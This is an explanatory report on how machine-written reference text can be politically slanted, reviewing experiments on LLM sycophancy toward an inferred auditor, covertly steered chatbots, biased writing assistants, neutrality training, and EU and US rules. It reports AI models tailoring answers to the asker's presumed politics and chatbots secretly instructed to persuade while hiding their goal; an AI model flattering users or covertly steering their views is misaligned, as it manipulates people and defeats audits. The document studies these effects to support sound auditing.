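The auditor's questions are part of the context and may affect the answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, common questionnaires for measuring political bias. They changed only a sentence about who was asking.

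For the main comparison, the researchers took 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They checked whether each of the models' answers was closer to those of Democrats or of Republicans. On 30 of the most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Stated identity of the person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model expects the asker to want the Democratic answer (average) |
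|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the person asking was a conservative Republican, the first figure fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved to the Republican side. When the person was a progressive, it rose by only 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure of distance between sets of answers, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, partly because the models started near the Democratic end and had less room to move left.

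Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were adapting their answers to an assumed asker before the prompt stated any identity. When prompted to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format. If models associate researchers with left-leaning views, a standard audit may partly measure how models tailor their answers to the auditor's presumed preferences.

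The evidence that stated identities change the answers is strong. The effect appeared in every model and persisted when the researchers repeated the questions. Whether an imagined researcher explains the default lean to the left is less clear. The models rated the likely asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Telling them that a retiree or an "ordinary American" was asking moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth of the conservative shift. Saying that a student doing homework was asking made practically no difference. The researchers acknowledge that the lean might not disappear under a truly neutral prompt, if such a prompt exists.

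The models may also have treated the conservative identity partly as an instruction to give a conservative answer. The researchers expect that this contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. The experiment measured one-letter answers to survey questions, which are very different from encyclopedia articles, so it doesn't show how much an article would change.

Measured bias can depend on the questions as well as on who asks them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared nine leading models' answers to abstract policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice service, with their positions on real Swiss referendums. It found that the models' measured political bias differed between the two.

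Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the asker's identity and report how much the answers change, along with the default result. For reference-style text, the auditor should begin with the request the real product sends, because a questionnaire may suggest a different audience. The auditor can then repeat the test with other requesters, which in the Harnwick audit could be someone who gives no identity, a progressive, a conservative and a university researcher. With 30 subjects, five articles for each, two versions of the instruction and these four requesters, the test requires 30 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 1,200 articles.

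The auditor should compare the two instructions separately for each requester, so that the audience is constant within each comparison. If the suspect instruction removes the shopkeepers' figures for every requester, the audience can't explain the omission. If it removes them only for progressives, the omission depends on both the instruction and the audience, and an audit that used only the researcher's identity would have missed it.

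## Measuring the effect on readers

A slanted article may not change anyone's opinion. Comparing people who already read different sources can't show whether it does, because people tend to choose sources that suit their views. A publisher who wants to know whether Entry A makes people like the Harnwick charge should randomly assign readers to entries.

With enough readers, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except what they read. Any difference in their opinions afterwards is then due either to the text or to chance. Researchers often express the difference in standard deviations, as Cohen's d:

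d = (M₁ − M₀) / SD

M₁ and M₀ are the two groups' mean opinions, and SD measures how much opinions vary between individuals.

Comparing Entry A with no entry measures the effect of reading about the charge. To measure the effect of the slant, the publisher should compare Entry A with an entry that contains the four most widely reported facts.

### Four versions of two events

Shu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 1,912 people, sampled to resemble the US population. Each participant read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and about a campaign that began in 1968, in which the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, demanded courses on the histories of students of colour.

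One group read summaries from Wikipedia, and three groups read summaries by GPT-4o with default, liberal or conservative framing. The researchers produced the framed versions by giving the model political opinions from survey data. After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

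| Summary | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. This description makes the change sound larger than it is, because it depends on the two means happening to fall on either side of 3.5.

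The default summaries differed from Wikipedia's in slant but were also easier to read, and Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. The liberal and conservative versions are better matched, because the same model wrote both for the same task. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This difference is the experiment's best evidence that an undisclosed instruction can influence readers through factually accurate text.

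### Liberal, moderate and conservative readers

The liberal summaries moved liberals by 0.205 points, moderates by 0.177 and conservatives by 0.190, all significantly. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.173 points to the right. This doesn't prove that conservatives responded differently from other readers, since an effect can be significant in one group and not another by chance.

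The default summaries had a significant effect overall but not in any of the three groups, most likely because each group is much smaller than the whole sample. With n readers in each of two conditions, the standard error of d is about √(2/n). The full experiment had about 478 readers per condition, so the standard error was about 0.065. An effect of 0.14 is just over twice that, barely enough for significance.

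If the three ideological groups were equally large, each had about 159 readers per condition and a standard error of about 0.11. Even if the true effect of the default summaries were 0.14 in every group, the experiment would detect it in any given group only about 24% of the time and miss it in all three about 44% of the time.

Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian analyses, which gave moderate support for the default summaries having no effect within each group. But such analyses compare zero with a range of possible effects, and if that range includes large ones, the result can support zero even when there is a small real effect. The overall effect can't be 0.14 if the effect in every group is zero, unless the conditions happened to have different mixes of liberals and conservatives.

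The evidence for the default effect is therefore tentative, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.27 by the same rough calculation. The evidence for the effect of the liberal framing is much stronger. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d needs about 16/d² readers per condition, or about 800 for an effect of 0.14. Detecting that effect separately in each of three ideological groups requires about 2,400 readers per condition.

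The experiment covered only two events and one model, which is now old, and measured opinions immediately after reading. Most Americans know little about either event, so the same slant might have less effect on a familiar subject. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a text, although many people skim encyclopedia articles.

### Remembering the facts

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested what readers remembered. In their first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle strike, either in a ChatGPT summary or in a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. Those who read the ChatGPT summary answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48). A second experiment found an effect of the same size when the comparison text came from Wikipedia. It used the same events, four kinds of summary and number of participants as the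 experiment on opinions, so it appears to be the same experiment with a different outcome measured.

Readers of the slanted summaries, both liberal and conservative, scored higher on recall than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher than readers of the default one. The researchers told half the participants whether a human or an AI had written the text, but this made no significant difference to the scores.

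These results suggest that people can learn the facts correctly from a slanted text and still form different opinions. But the test in the second experiment included only facts that appeared in all four versions, so it couldn't measure whether readers were unaware of facts their version left out. Someone who read Entry A might remember all four of its facts and still not know that poorer drivers pay a larger share of their income. A test for the Harnwick entries should therefore cover all six facts, including those each entry omits.

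### Slanted summaries in search results

Much machine-written reference text now appears above search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none.

Compared with reading no summary, reading a summary about benefits shifted attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations, and reading one about harms shifted them by 0.27 in the opposite direction. The summaries about benefits had no significant effect on what people intended to do (0.09) or which policies they supported (0.04). The summaries about harms had effects of 0.21 on intentions and 0.23 on policy support.

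Moving a summary about harms from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, but did not significantly change intentions or support for policies. An auditor should measure these outcomes separately, because a text can change how people feel about a subject without changing which policies they support.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In other experiments, people write with a model's help. Early studies suggested that a biased writing assistant can affect reviews of films and restaurants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an assistant could also change opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others received suggestions from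 GPT-3, which the researchers had configured to argue for one side.

People who used an assistant that favoured social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19. Few participants noticed the bias. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it.

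*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended earlier work with two experiments. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing. In the second, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded the second group's opinions weeks earlier.

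Participants with the biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that, in the first experiment, the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words also shifted.

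These results don't apply directly to people who only read. Some participants in the first experiment read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without help. Their opinions moved less than those of people who wrote with the assistant, so writing with it must have added to the arguments' effect.

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging an AI assistant's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then built on those suggestions. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A Wikipedia editor who drafts with a biased assistant is in the same position, and may be influenced more than the people who later read the article.

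### Labels and warnings

Telling readers that a machine wrote a text seems to do little to reduce its influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96).

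Disclosing a chatbot's purpose reduces its influence more than labeling it as AI, at least in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. Participants probably learned nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% of them in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

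Even a general warning can make language models less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, these warnings cut the change in opinion during a conversation by about 48%. Adding which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who were told that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party.

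By contrast, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning writers about their assistant's bias, either before or after the task, did not reduce the shift. The results may differ because the participants were doing different things. Someone talking to a chatbot that argues for a policy can treat its replies as one side of a debate, but a writer who accepts a suggestion makes it part of their own argument. The wording, topics and models also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

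None of these experiments tested a warning on a calm encyclopedia article. In the experiments on labels and conversation, the messages and chatbots openly argued for something, so people who knew the purpose had an argument to resist. Entry A has no argument to resist, and a warning doesn't tell readers which facts are missing. A publisher could test this by adding a general warning to some copies of Entry A and a list of the omitted facts to others.

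### Steering in everyday conversation

The most realistic experiment produced the smallest effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users kept the unmodified chatbot.

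After eight weeks, the steered users' opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers gave some of the other users at the end, moved opinions by 0.36.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the steered users' conversations, and 40% of these users never saw it mentioned. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, since the estimated effect on people who received the chatbot's argument because of the instruction was still only 0.068. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

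Steered users rated the service as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. So some of them seem to have noticed something, although most people who wrote with a biased assistant did not.

Reading an encyclopedia entry is different, because the reader has chosen the subject and the whole text is about it. A side experiment on the same service is a closer comparison. Velez and colleagues instructed the chatbot to give either a favourable or a balanced view of social media, and paid users to discuss the subject with it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries.

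These experiments don't show how an unsteered chatbot affects its users, because everyone in them used a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (2026) examined opinions before and after 4,088 conversations about policy. About 44% of participants said that talking to the model had changed their views, and the researchers attribute the changes to discussing the issue, not just to thinking about it or using a chatbot. Deliberative polls (organised discussions among citizens) had reduced polarisation between the parties, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot conversations did. A change of opinion doesn't necessarily mean that the model was slanted, since people may have learned something.

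### How long the effects last

Shu and colleagues measured opinions only once, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't test whether the shift lasted for weeks or months. The best evidence on how long such shifts last comes from studies of conversations.

| Source | What was measured | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Opinion of social media | Three weeks | 60% |
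| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | One month | 36–42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Donation decision | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

The middle row comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a series of experiments with British adults. In those experiments, conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model. The last row comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from that project's other experiments and found that about 14% of the AI's effect on them remained.

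The effect of a single article may fade at a different rate, but these results suggest that opinions measured immediately after reading overstate the lasting change. Repeated exposure could counteract the fading. Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and found no clear sign that the effect grew, though most users had seen only a few mentions. To measure lasting effects, an auditor should survey the same readers again after a month and recruit extra people at the start because some won't reply.

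### What a shift of 0.1 means for a population

An average shift of 0.1 on a five-point scale could mean that every reader moved by a tenth of a point, or that one in ten moved by a whole point and the rest didn't move, so the average alone doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

The effect is very hard to see in individual readers. By the AUC formula in the previous section, an effect of 0.14 means a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia's about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had no effect.

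A small shift in average opinion can change how many people fall above a cutoff. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution and the mean rises from 3.47 to 3.57, with an effect size of 0.14. The standard deviation is then about 0.71 (0.1 divided by 0.14). The share of readers above 3.5 rises from about 48% to 54%, but the share above 4.5 rises only from about 7% to 10%, because fewer people are close to that cutoff. The same shift can therefore look large or small depending on which cutoff the researcher chooses.

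For a whole population, the average shift also depends on how many people read the text and how much of the effect lasts:

Population shift = share who read it × shift among readers × share of the effect that remains

If 20% of people read the default summaries, their opinions shift by 0.1 points, and 40% of that effect remains after a month, the population's average opinion shifts by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.008 points. This would move about 4,500 people in every million across a dividing line near the middle of the scale. An ordinary opinion poll could detect a change only if there were many slanted articles, or one that nearly everyone read.

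Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That would be enough in a very close race, but only if the people whose opinions shifted also changed their votes, and the shift lasted until election day despite other influences. None of the experiments on reading measured votes. Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of covert steering would change support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in a hypothetical ballot, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. An effect of that size could decide a close vote, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no effect on the ballot.

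## Deciding how far to trust machine-written reference text

How much someone should check an article depends on what they will use it for and what they have access to. A reader usually has only the text and a few minutes. A publisher can run the model again, and a government agency can demand documents before it buys a system.

### What a reader can rely on

Machine-written reference text is safest for undisputed facts that a reader can quickly check, such as the year Harnwick introduced its charge or what nitrogen dioxide is. An instruction to favour the charge is unlikely to change how the text states these facts. The text can still contain ordinary errors (Adair found 32 in one Grokipedia article), so anyone who repeats a figure should first check it in the original source.

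A reader needs a second source for questions whose answers depend on which facts the writer selected, such as whether a policy worked, what caused a war, or whether a treatment is worth its risks. Entry A is a good source for the 12% fall in traffic but a poor one for judging whether the charge succeeded.

The second source should have a different origin from the first. More than half of Grokipedia's articles at launch credited Wikipedia, so agreement between the two may only mean that Grokipedia copied Wikipedia. Two chatbots that search the web may both have read the same press release. The most useful second source is often one whose author would have wanted to include what the first left out. For Harnwick, that could be the shopkeepers' association or a group that represents poorer drivers. A reader can learn which facts such a group mentions without accepting its conclusions.

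### What a publisher's safeguards can establish

| Safeguard | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | Wording that outsiders can read and test | That this prompt was running, or that nobody had added another |
| Record of sources, model version and settings for each article | What the model read, and which articles to redo if a source or instruction turns out to be faulty | Whether the sources were representative |
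| Paired generation before release | Whether an instruction changes the articles, and by how much | Slant that both versions share |
| Visible correction process | Who asked for a change, what the publisher decided and how long it took | Whether anyone noticed what was missing |
| Training for neutrality | A higher share of balanced answers to questions like those in the test | Balance in other tasks, or resistance to a slanted instruction |

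A publisher that can't do all of these should probably start with the record, because the others are much less useful without it. If the rule about official statistics turns out to be a mistake, the publisher can use the record to find every article the model wrote under it, rather than having to recheck the whole encyclopedia.

Paired generation can give false comfort if the sample is small. Suppose a publisher compares 30 randomly chosen articles with versions written without the instruction, and finds that the instruction removed no important facts. The highest rate r of such omissions that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies:

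(1 − r)³⁰ = 0.05

This gives r = 9.5%, so up to 95,000 articles in an encyclopedia of a million could have the problem. With 300 clean articles, the limit falls to about 1%, or 10,000 articles. The publisher should also sample contested subjects separately, because a random sample will consist mostly of subjects where an instruction would change little.

A correction process should let readers report missing facts, but Grokipedia's system of highlighting passages does not. A publisher could add a form that asks for the fact and a source, then publish each decision with its date.

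### Training a model to be neutral

The study by Hoffmann and colleagues shows how much training can achieve. Four writers produced its 300 questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the US, and criticised each other's drafts. They deliberately made some answers one-sided so that a model could learn from bad examples as well as good ones.

The researchers used these examples to train PaLM 2, an older Google model. They first trained it to imitate the 132 best answers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Next, they used all 300 examples to train a reward model, which predicts how human annotators would score an answer for neutrality. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which PaLM 2 wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

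They tested each version on 1,190 new questions, including 300 on topics that were not in the training data. Gemini 1.5 judged whether each answer was neutral. Other automated checks looked for supporting details, such as facts and examples, and for oversimplification. The table combines the results for familiar and new topics, and each row adds one step to the row above.

| Version | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplified |
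|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 41% | 56% | 34% |
| With an instruction to be neutral | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| With training on the best answers | 97% | 60% | 31% |
| With reinforcement learning | 99% | 85% | 9% |

The instruction alone roughly doubled the share of neutral answers, but it also made them less detailed. A publisher that relies on such an instruction may get text that mentions both sides but gives few reasons for either. Training restored the detail. The final version did as well on new topics as on familiar ones, so it had not just memorised the examples. The imitation step also mattered, because reinforcement learning without it produced only 84% neutral answers.

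The improvement from 41% to 97% is large enough to be convincing, but the difference between 97% and 99% is less certain. Gemini disagreed with the human label on 5% of the 300 original examples. It also had only the question and the answer, with no list of facts, so it could easily have missed an omission.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model still invented facts, and the test did not check accuracy. When asked about gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party), the model wrote that 18 US states had laws against it as of 2023. A precise figure like this counts as a supporting detail whether or not it is true.

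For an encyclopedia, the choice of topics may be the most serious limitation. The researchers left out subjects on which scientists agree, so the examples never showed the model when one view should get most of the space. A model trained this way could learn to present every subject as evenly disputed. The researchers aimed to help people understand each other's views, and they say that how to define neutrality for a product remains an open question. They also didn't test whether a slanted system prompt could undo the training.

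### Wikipedia's rule on machine-written articles

English Wikipedia restricts machine-written text instead of trying to make it neutral. In March 2026, its editors tightened the guideline *Writing articles with large language models*, which now prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and they may use one to help translate articles from other Wikipedias if they check the result. Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed machine writing, such as references that don't exist. Other language editions set their own rules.

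This rule prevents an operator's hidden instruction from openly shaping thousands of articles, but it is hard to enforce. Detectors perform poorly on the small edits that Wikipedians make with AI, so the rule depends largely on editors being honest about how they wrote something. It also doesn't address slant in human writing, which other policies cover.

### Manipulation and labelling under EU law

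The EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation and requires labels on some machine-written text. Both provisions could apply to covertly steered text.

Article 5 has prohibited certain manipulative AI practices since 2 February 2025. A practice is illegal under its first clause only if it meets several conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
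- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The distortion doesn't have to be intentional. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers widened the original proposal so that the effect alone is enough. But the threshold for harm is high. Recital 29, which gives the reasons for the ban, refers in particular to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's prohibitions.

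Entry A would almost certainly be legal under this clause, even if the city had secretly ordered it. Readers might like the charge slightly more, but a small change of opinion is neither a distorted decision nor a significant harm. There would be a stronger case for a violation if an article about a medicine left out a dangerous side effect because of a manufacturer's hidden instruction. Someone who took the medicine because of the article could be seriously hurt. Most political slant in reference text falls between these cases, much closer to the first.

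The labelling duty covers far more text. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a publisher must clearly label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one, as the law firm COBALT notes. Companies that provide AI systems must also add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

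In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives an example close to the Harnwick entries, in which a newspaper's website publishes a machine-written summary of a town council's decision. The summary needs a label at the start of the text, not in the terms of use. A chatbot's news summary needs no label if only the person who requested it can see it. Publishers also don't have to label anything generated before 2 August 2026, so older machine-written articles can legally stay unlabelled.

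An exception covers text that a person has reviewed, or that is under editorial control, if a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines require the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, including the accuracy of the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or simply having an editorial policy is not enough. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

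But an editor could check all four facts in Entry A, find them correct and publish the entry without a label. The guidelines mention the trustworthiness of sources but don't explicitly require a reviewer to look for missing facts. Even a label would tell readers only that a machine wrote the entry, not what instructions the machine had. The Act makes someone accountable for the text, so readers can complain to that person, but it doesn't ensure that the text is balanced.

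### US rules for federal buyers

The US rules deal with slant more directly, but they apply only to what the federal government buys. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two principles for language models. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

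That exception is close to the distinction between covert steering and open advocacy. The rule applies only to intentional judgements, so it probably doesn't cover an unplanned latent bias, although the truth-seeking principle might.

The memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include the principles in new contracts for language models, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. It doesn't cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there too.

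The memo has two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, an agency must ask the vendor for:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product)
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

None of these necessarily includes the system prompt. If its planned use calls for it, an agency can request more documentation, including system prompts, bias test results, and any instructions or filters that a reseller has added. The memo suggests that systems for public use may need this extra documentation, so an agency that wants a model to write public reference pages should request it from the start. The agency should also run its own paired test, because the memo allows vendors to evaluate themselves, which Hickok (2026) objects to.

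Neither the order nor the memo defines a measure of neutrality or a passing score. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, a phrase the memo leaves out when it restates the principle. This creates a risk that vendors will aim for whatever the current government considers neutral. A fixed test with published questions, scored by people from both parties, would reduce that risk.

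The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many federal agencies, has been drafting a standard contract clause on AI. Companies criticised the first draft for lacking objective standards on bias, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The June 2026 version contained a new framework for the two principles and extended the clause's obligations to developers and other suppliers (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections in August, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

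GSA then issued a revised clause without waiting for formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported on 1 October in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that agencies could use it immediately, but Robles (2026) wrote in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it would take effect on 19 October. Buyers and vendors should work from this version because it includes changes industry groups requested.

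All these disclosures go to the agency. The order gives readers of the agency's published pages no right to see the instructions behind them.

### Are machine-written reference works worse than human ones?

Defenders of machine-written reference works point out that human ones are slanted too. Researchers have measured political slant in Wikipedia, and a traditional encyclopedia depends on the judgement of a few editors. A model can follow an instruction to be balanced, and a publisher can test it on thousands of subjects. The publisher can also have the model write the same article again without a given instruction, whereas a human author would still remember the instruction.

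Critics answer that one hidden instruction can alter millions of articles at once. Slanting many Wikipedia articles takes many edits, which other editors can see and undo, whereas a company can change a system prompt without anyone outside the company knowing.

A simple model helps compare these positions. Suppose the slant of each article is the sum of a shared part, b, and an individual part that varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of σ. Across n articles, the average slant is b, give or take about σ/√n. If σ is 0.5 on the balance score and there are 1,000 articles, the individual parts typically move the average by only about 0.016, while an instruction that adds 0.1 to every article moves it by the full 0.1.

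This supports the critics, because each article someone reads pushes them in the same direction. It also supports the defenders' claim about testing, because a shared slant of 0.1, though too small to detect in one article, is about six times the random error across 1,000 articles. An auditor with a sound baseline would almost certainly detect it.

Human encyclopedias also have a shared slant, because their editors often come from similar backgrounds and use similar sources. But no Wikipedia editor can change the whole encyclopedia as quickly as someone with access to a model's prompt can change its output. In May 2025, one unauthorised edit to a prompt altered Grok's replies across X within hours. A company can also remove a bad instruction in minutes, although articles already written under it stay slanted until someone regenerates them.

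Both sides tend to overstate their safeguards. Public disputes improve an article only if people take part in them. Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia's more heavily revised articles were less biased, which suggests that neglected pages benefit less. Testing at scale protects readers only if someone does it and publishes the results. Outsiders can't test the instructions behind Grokipedia, for example, because xAI hasn't released them.

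The results on neutrality training and on summaries written under neutral instructions suggest that a machine-written encyclopedia could be as balanced as a human-written one, perhaps more so. But readers have little reason to believe this about a particular encyclopedia unless outsiders can test it. For now, the critics have the better argument about works with secret instructions, though their argument would be much weaker against a publisher that released its instructions and sources, kept old versions, and let independent auditors rerun the system.

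### Does disclosing the instruction help readers?

Revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect on opinions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but disclosure probably helps less when the slant comes from an omission. If the publisher printed "This article uses only official statistics" above the Harnwick entry, readers would learn that the model ignored some sources, but not that shop visits fell by 3%. To find that out, they would have to guess that the shopkeepers keep their own figures. Readers would learn even less from a vague instruction such as "be objective", and when the bias is latent, there is no instruction to disclose.

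The same disclosure is much more useful to an auditor, who can remove the rule, run the model again and see which facts reappear. A publisher could also do this and list the missing facts, with their sources, below the article, though in many cases it would make more sense to include them in the article.

### How much checking to do

In the table below, stakes are high if a misleading article could affect someone's health, money, legal rights or reputation, or a public decision. A subject is contested if informed people disagree about it or if someone would gain from a particular account of it. "Full access" means the reader can see everything the model was given and can run the model again.

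| Stakes | Contested? | With only the article | With full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Use it, but look up any figure before repeating it | Check a random sample of articles for errors |
| Low | Yes | Use it for background, and read one source with a different origin before forming a view | Compare it with a version written under a neutral instruction |
| High | No | Confirm each fact at its original source | Confirm each fact, and record the sources and model version |
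| High | Yes | Don't rely on it; work from independent sources and use the article only to find leads | Publish or rely on it only after a paired test, a check against an independent list of facts, and approval by a named editor who knows the subject |
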